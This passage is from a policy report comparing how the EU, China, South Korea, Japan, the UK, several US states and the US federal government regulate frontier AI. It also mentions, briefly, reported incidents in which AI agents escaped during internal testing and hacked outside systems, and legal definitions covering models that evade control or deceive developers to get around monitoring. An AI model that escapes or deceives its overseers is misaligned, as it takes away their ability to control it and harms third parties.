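The complaint that the Code is vague is stronger. The Code repeatedly asks for "appropriate" measures, which it defines as those suitable and necessary to assess and reduce systemic risk, so a company's lawyers cannot know in advance what the AI Office will accept. The drafters had a good reason to leave room for judgment, since a fixed list of tests would be out of date within months. But the flexibility could also benefit the companies, as vague wording in their own frameworks does. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves. They want the EU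 to be able to check claims about training compute and test results, though with 36 evaluators it could check only a few.

The evidence on whether the Act delays releases in the EU is mixed, because several laws can affect the same decision. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. But the Act's duties for models were still a year away, and Meta's main dispute with regulators was over whether privacy law allowed it to train on Europeans' posts. Restrictions from outside Europe can also limit access. Cornelißen notes that US restrictions were the reason customers lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

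The Act could still delay some releases. A company may need a few more weeks to finish its risk assessment and find outside evaluators, and a small developer may decide that the European market is not worth the effort. The Code limits the delay by letting companies send the full Model Report late, and the Act requires no approval before release. The law is meant to delay a release when the company has found a serious risk and is fixing it.

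## How do China, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom regulate frontier AI?

Outside the EU, few national governments have passed binding rules for frontier models. Of these four countries, only South Korea has a law with safety duties that depend on training compute, and the government has promised not to fine anyone during the law's first year.

| Country | Main instrument | Rule for the most capable models | Responsible body | Penalties |
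|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Generative AI measures (2023) and amended Cybersecurity Law (2026) | Guidance only | Cyberspace Administration of China | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act (in force January 2026) | Safety duties from 10^26 FLOP | Ministry of Science and ICT | Up to 30 million won, after a grace period |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act (2025) | Guidance only | AI Strategy Headquarters, led by the prime minister | None |
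| United Kingdom | No frontier law; a cybersecurity bill is before Parliament | None yet | None; the AI Security Institute tests by agreement | None specific to frontier models |

### China: strict on content, undecided on capability

China regulates generative AI mainly when a company offers it to the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services for people in mainland China, but not models that a company only studies or uses internally. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this filing system as the main way for generative AI services to get clearance. The system is closer to a licence than anything in South Korea, Japan or the United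 Kingdom.

Under a 2024 Chinese technical standard, the developer prepares at least 2,000 test questions for the assessment. When tested on samples of questions, the model must give acceptable answers at least 90% of the time. Unacceptable answers include those that undermine socialist values, discriminate or infringe someone's rights. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer, so a company cannot pass with a model that avoids every sensitive subject.

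These tests mostly examine a model's answers, and a model that answers acceptably may still have dangerous abilities. The focus on answers fits the regulator, the CAC, whose director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. Asia Society points out that his dual role ties AI regulation directly to the control of information. If a company breaks the measures, the authorities can fine it under China's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws or suspend the service.

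China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. It commits the government to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the worst network security failures to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). But the article on AI mostly addresses the government, and it gives frontier developers no specific duty to test for dangerous capabilities or publish a safety framework.

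China addresses loss of control in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not legally binding. The national cybersecurity standards committee and the country's computer emergency response centre published the framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later, under the CAC's guidance. Version 2.0 covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, and it introduces a system for grading risks. Asia Society considers it the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks. Chinese regulators often make voluntary standards compulsory, so the framework may indicate what later rules will cover.

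In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. The commitments cover safety teams, testing, data security and transparency. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a more detailed framework for frontier risks. No regulator enforces the commitments or the framework.

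China also has no equivalent of the British institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions. It does not test models itself, although several members do. According to Asia Society, its members have good relations with the leading Chinese developers but have not worked inside them as closely as American government testers have inside American companies. In mid-2026, responsibility for AI was still spread across ministries for industry, planning, science, public security and foreign affairs. No single body had both the expertise to evaluate a frontier model and the authority to act on the result. This gap also affects diplomacy, because China and the United States agreed in May 2026 to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

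Chinese regulators therefore have plenty of power over a chatbot that is about to be released to the public, but much less over a model before that point. If a model escaped during internal testing, as in the incident that led to the Hugging Face breach, the generative AI measures would not apply. The authorities could still use ordinary cybersecurity and criminal law, but only after the damage was done.

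### South Korea: a compute threshold with small fines

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it came into force on 22 January 2026. The act supports the AI industry and imposes duties on companies. It applies to activity abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, but exempts AI used solely for national defence or security.

The law has separate rules for "high-impact" systems, such as those used in health care or hiring, and requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI. The frontier rule applies only to systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, the same figure as in California and ten times the EU's threshold. The model with 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP from the earlier example would therefore face the EU's systemic risk duties but not South Korea's frontier rule. Under the law's implementing decree, a system must also use the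 most advanced technology and pose a risk of broad, serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the law took effect, the science ministry knew of no model that met all these conditions.

A company whose system does meet them must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report on its measures to the Ministry of Science and ICT. These duties broadly resemble those in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, but are less detailed than the EU's Code of Practice.

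The two laws differ most in their penalties. South Korea's ministry cannot fine a company simply because its risk assessment is poor. It must first investigate and order the company to correct the problem, and can fine it up to 30 million won (about $20,000) if it disobeys. The same maximum applies to a company that fails to tell users about generative AI, or to a large foreign company that fails to appoint a representative in South Korea. For a company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, one of the thresholds for needing a representative, the maximum fine is 0.003% of revenue, compared with 3% under the EU law.

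The government announced a grace period of at least a year before it imposes these fines, so the first could come in late January 2027 at the earliest. The ministry can use the time to advise companies, but the delay also means that nobody yet knows how strictly the ministry will interpret the frontier rule. The power to order a company to stop or correct a violation is probably a greater threat to a large developer than the fine.

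### Japan: cooperation and publicity

Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and the law took full effect that September. Its main purpose is to increase AI research and use. It created an AI Strategy Headquarters, which the prime minister leads and all cabinet ministers belong to, and required the government to adopt a national AI plan.

Companies that develop or use AI have a duty to cooperate with the government's measures. If improper use of AI harms people's rights, the government can investigate, then give guidance and advice to the companies involved. The law sets no fines, and it has no threshold for frontier models. When ministers presented the law, they said the government could publish the names of companies responsible for serious abuses. Existing laws on privacy, copyright and crime still apply to AI, with their own penalties.

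Japan's closest thing to a rule for frontier AI is in the AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries published in April 2024. In them, the ministries ask developers of the most advanced systems to follow the principles of the G7's Hiroshima Process. Japan's AI safety institute, also founded in 2024, writes guides to testing but cannot require a company to submit a model.

Publicity can be a real sanction in Japan, where companies depend on the goodwill of ministries and business customers and usually follow official advice. Its effect on a foreign developer with few Japanese partners is less certain. The approach also limits what Japan gained from the 2026 Paris Declaration, because companies promised there to follow national safety standards, and Japan's are mostly advice.

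### The United Kingdom: a long-promised frontier law

The United Kingdom has discussed binding rules for frontier developers for longer than most countries but has not passed any. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding regulation of the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. According to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*, Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after Labour won, had also promised a law requiring companies to share their test results.

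The UK government first planned a short bill that would have made companies submit large language models to the AI Security Institute for testing, according to Tech Monitor. In 2025 it put this off in favour of a broader bill that would also cover copyright, but that bill did not appear either. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which sets out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, announced 37 bills but no further regulation of AI, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. One of the 37 would let companies test innovative AI products under temporarily relaxed rules.

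The incidents of the summer changed the government's position. Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that by early September, ministers were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. But they disagreed about how far new rules should go and which risks to cover, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

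The UK government chose to work through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The bill mainly concerns essential services, data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computer systems. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced on 12 October that the government would explore using the bill against loss of control, and would look at ways to identify and report near misses. A week later the government tabled an amendment on AI cybersecurity incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that detailed rules will follow in secondary legislation after consultation with industry. Developers will therefore not immediately know what they have to do when the bill passes.

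The amendment's reach is debatable. In a critical opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets it as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and penalise companies that refuse. She argues that if an energy company uses a model, the law could cover the model's developer as a critical supplier. She objects that Parliament had very little time to examine such a broad power. The objection is fair, but the power is broad partly because the details were left until later, and ministers could still write narrow rules.

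Companies the bill already covers would have to give a first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours, even if the incident had not yet disrupted a service, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). As introduced in November 2025, the bill allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The House of Commons had considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to examine the bill again on 7 December.

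For now, the United Kingdom relies on the AI Security Institute and the voluntary cooperation of developers. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute but identified ten gaps around it. British law does not define acceptable risk, give officials access to models or provide a power to halt a release. Nor does it require developers to prove safety before release or to report incidents. The committee also found a lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims, and insufficient safeguards for internal use, open-weight releases, liability and whistleblowers.

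The committee's MPs recommended legislation against known risks, a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. The EU already has rules on most of these points, so the list is more politically awkward than new for a government that wants to lead on AI safety. A general duty would last longer than a list of tests, but courts and companies would need time to work out what it requires.

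### The Dumfries House Principles

While the bill was still in Parliament, the UK gained another voluntary text, the Dumfries House Principles on AI. King Charles III brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts discussions on international affairs, ran confidential talks over the following weeks. The foundation announced the principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December (Ditchley Foundation, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI*, 2026). People from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI took part.

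Four of the ten principles bear most directly on frontier risks. They call for prudence at the frontier, accountability for those who hold power, human responsibility for the gravest decisions, and AI that is safe, honest and transparent by design. The other six describe AI as an engine of progress, ask that it serve people and the environment, extend the principles to the physical world, and call for fairly shared benefits, fulfilling work and better education.

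Each principle comes with practical implications, according to Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026). For instance, anyone affected by a major decision on health, justice, education or security should be able to appeal to a human if AI played a part in the decision. An outsider could check whether this happens, but the headline principle "Prudence at the frontier" is not specific enough to check because it contains no risk threshold and no promise to stop development, both of which companies accepted in Seoul.

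It is also unclear how firmly the companies are committed. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* follows the BBC in calling them signatories, while the Ditchley Foundation refers only to participants and says the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system. There are no penalties, and no organisation monitors compliance. Thesis9 reports that Stuart Russell welcomed the principles but told the BBC that recent cyberattacks showed companies could not go on as if they alone decided what happens. The principles may help campaigners embarrass a company that ignores them, but they fill none of the ten gaps that the MPs had described sixteen days earlier.

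### Why the four approaches differ

Whether a country has frontier developers explains part of the difference. China has them and can order them to change or withdraw a product. It also wants them to catch up with American companies, which may be one reason it has left its guidance on extreme risks voluntary. The British committee noted that most leading developers are based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American. South Korea and Japan have capable developers, including Naver and Samsung in South Korea, and neither government wants to burden them while they are behind the leading companies.

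Legal traditions also matter. China regulates AI by extending a system it built to control online information. Japan has long used official advice to govern business. The United Kingdom has usually left AI to existing sector regulators, and no single regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model. South Korea put industrial support and regulation into one statute under one ministry, which has to promote the companies it supervises.

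All four countries have industrial aims that give them a reason to keep rules for frontier models light. UK ministers hope that AI will raise productivity, and the committee of MPs cites estimates that it could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The committee argued that these gains are a reason to regulate, because people will not adopt AI they do not trust. The Japanese government also links adoption to trust, but prefers to build trust through guidance.

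Alliances affect South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom more than they affect China. As American allies, all three have access to technology and intelligence to protect, and British testers learned in September that they could lose access to new models at the White House's request. Prime Minister Andy Burnham still hopes for an agreement through the G20 but, as Thesis9 reports, has warned that waiting for its November 2027 summit would be too slow.

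### What can a country without frontier developers enforce?

A government can set conditions for selling a model in its territory, wherever the developer is based. It can fine the developer's local subsidiary, require a local representative, or block the service. China's generative AI measures allow the authorities to block foreign services that break the rules. How well this works depends on what the developer would lose by leaving. The EU can threaten fines worth a large share of a company's revenue, whereas a South Korean fine of 30 million won might be smaller than the legal fees needed to avoid it.

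Smaller markets also risk companies releasing products there late or not at all. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the United Kingdom compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. She blames regulation, but the United Kingdom has no frontier AI rules, which is a reason for caution about blaming such rules in particular. Privacy and online safety laws, or companies' own priorities, could explain some of the delays.

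Losing access would also weaken a country's defences. In October 2026, somebody using OpenAI's tools found a flaw in PHP, a programming language used on an estimated 70% of websites. If a government bans a model that can find such flaws, its own security teams can no longer use it, but attackers abroad still can.

A more promising method is to regulate the model's customers. A government has authority over the hospitals, banks and power companies in its own country, and can forbid them to rely on a model unless the developer provides test results and reports incidents. The British bill could work roughly this way if ministers treat developers as critical suppliers. A developer that refuses would lose those customers, and the government would not need to win a court case against a foreign company.

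None of these methods gives a government much control over what happens inside a foreign AI lab. It can demand access to a model before release, but a British or Japanese statute will not resolve the conflict if the developer's own government forbids sharing it. It can require incident reports without being able to check whether they are complete. It has the least control over open-weight models, because even if a hospital obeys a ban on one, an attacker abroad can still use that model against the hospital.

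## What do California, New York and Illinois require?

California, New York and Illinois have passed more detailed rules for frontier developers than most national governments. California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require much less of developers than a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

### SB 1047 and the veto

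Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, as well as some expensive modified versions. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the bill's text.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to shut it down fully. This meant stopping the training, the model itself and every modified copy under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer would also have had to write a safety framework specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it.

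The bill mainly required developers to take reasonable care. A developer could not release a model, or use it for anything beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable "critical harm". Critical harm included mass casualties from a CBRN weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from serious crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight.

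From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to identify any customer using enough of it to train a covered model.

If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the state's Attorney General could have sued for damages and a penalty. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. If that computing cost $200 million, the maximums would have been $20 million and $60 million.

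Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he warned that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one, according to The Decoder's *Newsom rejects California's AI bill, says it gives false sense of security*.

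Both objections are reasonable, but they probably do not fully explain the veto. The law Newsom signed a year later has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and places most of its duties on high-revenue companies, so it focuses even more on large developers. It differs from SB 1047 mainly in how much it requires of them. CSIS notes that the industry strongly opposed SB 1047 and that the shutdown duty was one of the bill's most controversial parts.

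### From an expert report to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to help the state develop "workable guardrails" (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). Its leaders were the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

The group published its advice in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). According to National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025), the report took a "trust but verify" approach and recommended transparency, incident reporting and thresholds that adapt as the technology changes. It also supported whistleblower protection and evaluations by outside experts.

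Wiener's new bill, SB 53, cites the report and turns much of its advice into law, but the final version omits most of the "verify" part. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which summarises successive versions of the bill, shows that one draft required independent audits from 2030, a requirement legislators later removed. The same draft required companies to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", while the final law requires them only to describe how they "approach" testing. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose.

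Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

### Three laws with one template

New York's legislature had already passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it that December, but only after legislators agreed to change it. The amendment replaced the original text with one modelled on California's law. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

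| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
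| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |

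These details come from the enacted texts: SB 53 in AGORA's archive, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. California's start date comes from Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Some summaries differ, including CSIS's, which gives Illinois a 15-day deadline and says SB 53 applies from 2027.

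**Which developers are covered.** In all three states, a company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a company that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the first training run and 3 × 10^25 to improve the model has crossed the threshold. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer.

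Most duties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must still publish basic facts about each new model, report safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But only large developers face civil penalties for breaking these rules, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue could miss a reporting deadline without risking one.

The compute threshold may also exclude some leading companies. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted only three models above it in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Anthropic's Mythos was not among them, perhaps only because outsiders could not estimate its training compute. If Mythos was below the threshold, its hacking ability would support Newsom's objection to judging models by their size.

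**What counts as a catastrophic risk.** The three definitions are the same. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a CBRN weapon;
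- carry out a cyberattack, or act in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information already publicly available in a similar form, and from lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

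A large developer must publish a **safety framework** and follow it. The framework covers ten topics, including the company's risk thresholds, its safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, its use of outside evaluators and the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

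For each new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must send the authorities a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

California and New York require frameworks to cover the same ten topics, but New York requires companies to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each one. Its authorities may therefore have more reason to reject a vague framework, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' framework requirements identical.

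None of the three laws limits how much risk a company may accept or bans it from releasing a dangerous model. SB 1047 would have done both, although it set the limit broadly, at "unreasonable risk".

### Incidents and whistleblowers

The laws require companies to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first three are harm from a catastrophic risk, theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, and loss of control that leads to death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

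None of the three laws would require a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody was hurt.

New York and Illinois give companies less time than California to report an incident, and their deadlines can also start earlier. California allows 15 days from the discovery of an incident. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when a company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so it cannot wait for a long investigation to finish. Companies can correct a report later, which makes a short deadline easier to meet.

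California protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not stop them from warning the Attorney General, federal authorities or their managers about a serious danger or a violation of the law, and may not retaliate if they do. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

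SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only risk staff, far fewer people than SB 1047 would have covered, since that bill included all employees and many contractors. Other employees rely on California's general whistleblower law. Illinois has similar rules for risk staff, and it also amended its general whistleblower law to protect any employee who reports a violation of its AI act in good faith. New York removed the whistleblower section from its own act before the final version, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity.

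### Who enforces the laws

In each of the three states, only the Attorney General can sue for the main penalties. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and it is trivial for the largest developers. The total could grow if a court counted each missing document or late report as a separate violation.

New York's new office has more powers than its California counterpart. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with it before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, and renew the statement every two years. They also pay the office's running costs. If a company fails to file, the office can fine it $1,000 a day without suing. The office can also write detailed rules and consider new reporting requirements, so the requirements may become stricter without another vote in the legislature.

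Illinois has a similar filing system, with annual renewal. It charges large developers for the cost of administering the law.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. Large developers must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later.

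The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier AI safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make payment depend on the results. The company must let the auditor see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but it can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking.

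The audit report says whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material failures and assesses its internal controls. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

An auditor could, for example, discover that a company released a model without running the tests it had promised in its framework, which outsiders would struggle to learn from a published summary. But the law does not require the auditor to test the model or judge whether the company's risk thresholds are sensible, so a company with a vague framework could pass easily. The audit also does not cover the law's section on incident reporting.

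The Illinois act is weaker than California's SB 1047 on officials' access to audit reports. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General read the full report, while the Illinois act lets companies redact the copy they give officials. Another part of the act allows for the possibility that officials may hold unredacted copies, but it does not clearly require companies to provide them.

The audits will also need standards. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to write binding rules for auditors. Illinois refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but governments and researchers are still working out how to test frontier models reliably. The first auditors will therefore have considerable influence over what an audit involves.

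### SB 53 in its first year

Much of the evidence about how SB 53 is working is confidential. Anyone can read a company's safety framework and its reports on new models, but incident reports, summaries of internal risks and whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised information about incidents each year, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives the first deadline as 1 January 2027. The Attorney General's annual reports on whistleblowers also begin in 2027. Therefore, a lack of public incident reports in 2026 is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

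It is also hard to tell how many frameworks exist because of SB 53, since twelve companies had already published one by December 2025. The law may have had more influence on later changes to frameworks, because a large developer that weakens its commitments without giving reasons, as some companies did before, now risks a penalty.

The breaches of summer 2026 showed that, under SB 53's incident rules, a company could lose control of a model that hacks a stranger's computers and have no duty to tell California. OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach only if it had caused death, injury or catastrophic harm, or if the agents had deceived the company in the way the law describes. That deception must occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and it is unclear whether an escape during a test meets that condition.

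Campaigners and researchers can compare a company's published framework with its behaviour, but they cannot sue for a penalty themselves and have to persuade the Attorney General to act.

### Michigan and Massachusetts

Two other bills were at earlier stages when CSIS reviewed them in mid-2026. Massachusetts' S. 2630 closely follows SB 53, with the same revenue and compute thresholds. Michigan's H.B. 4668 instead covers models that cost more than $5 million in computing if the developer has spent over $100 million on models in the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks the aim is to include efficient models such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model reportedly trained for about $6 million. The Michigan bill also requires independent audits, but lets developers decide whether and how to report incidents.

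### Useful experiments or a costly patchwork?

Supporters of state laws argue that states can try out different rules before Congress adopts any. CSIS argues this by noting that the strictest proposals failed while more modest ones became law. For example, New York's legislators dropped a special category for distilled models (smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones) because the category might soon have been out of date.

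That is useful evidence about what legislators and governors will accept, but not much evidence about which rules reduce risk. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, so nobody learned whether its shutdown duty or liability rules would have worked. Catastrophes are also rare, so a few years without one would not prove that a law had prevented any.

The Illinois audits could provide better evidence. Within a year or two after they begin, legislators elsewhere should know roughly what they cost, whether there are enough qualified auditors and whether the published reports contain anything new. Comparing the incident-reporting deadlines will be harder because the same few companies operate in all three states. Many will probably prepare every report within 72 hours, so California's longer deadline may make little difference.

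Opponents of state laws worry about cost. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at the firm Skadden, describes an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws. A large developer will have to send incident reports to three sets of officials, file disclosure statements in two states and pay for an audit in one. If it fails to report a serious incident, all three Attorneys General could seek a penalty. The laws let companies meet the incident rules by following an equivalent federal standard, if one exists and the state approves it, but they do not let a report to one state count in another.

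The patchwork argument is fairly weak for these three laws, though. They share their main definitions and thresholds, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that they use the same core template. A company can satisfy all three with one framework. The duplicated paperwork is a small expense for a company with over $500 million in revenue, and the audit, which costs more, is a new safeguard. California and Illinois also bar their cities from adding their own frontier rules.

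The argument would be stronger if the laws began to diverge. New York's office can add requirements, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, and courts in different states may interpret the same words differently. A law like Michigan's would cover models that the existing three leave out. US states have also introduced hundreds of AI bills on many subjects, which could burden smaller companies much more than the frontier laws do. The Trump administration wants a single federal law to replace such state rules, including those for frontier developers.

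## How does the US federal government act, and can it stop the states?

Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI by early December 2026, so presidents have relied on powers they already had: executive orders, agreements with developers and export controls. Only some of these measures bind companies.

| Measure | Date | What it means for developers | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 to January 2025 | Report large training runs and safety test results | Yes, while in force |
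| Testing agreements | From August 2024 | Give government testers access to new models | Only on companies that agree |
| AI Action Plan | July 2025 | No new duties | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | 2 June 2026 | Can offer the government early access to models | No |
| Export directive | 12 June 2026 | Anthropic had to block non-US citizens from two models | Yes |
| White House Accord | 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | No |

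### From reporting duties to an AI race

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* classes it as aimed mainly at the government itself, but the law firm Linklaters notes that it also imposed testing and reporting duties on developers. A company that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model had to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, the security of the model and the results of its safety tests. These duties were binding without a new vote in Congress because Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some control over industry for national defence.

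They lasted less than fifteen months, until President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Three days later he told officials to end the Biden-era measures on advanced models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated AI as a race for global dominance, mainly against China. It also called for research on controlling AI systems and for government tests of national security risks, although CSIS found few details on how the administration would carry this out. The plan was more specific about US states. Federal agencies would consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone networks, would examine whether those rules interfered with its work.

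### What Mythos changed

Until April 2026, the administration mostly saw regulation as a threat to American leadership. Its position shifted after Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software flaws by itself, including in systems the government depends on. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which such models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". CSIS describes this as the first time the second Trump administration had explored government review before release.

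The government also expanded its testing agreements to include Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. Those two agreements did not provide for publishing the results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Meta is not among the five companies that CSIS lists as having agreements, and the centre cannot force it to sign one.

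Trump did not sign Hassett's version of the order. Fortune (2026) reported that he cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May because he disliked the text, and told reporters he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China and everyone else. He signed a revised order on 2 June without a ceremony. Linklaters considered it friendlier to industry than the leaked drafts.

### A voluntary order, then a compulsory directive

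Under the final text of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", using classified tests of hacking ability. A developer can then ask whether its new model qualifies, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" that will receive it early to strengthen their defences.

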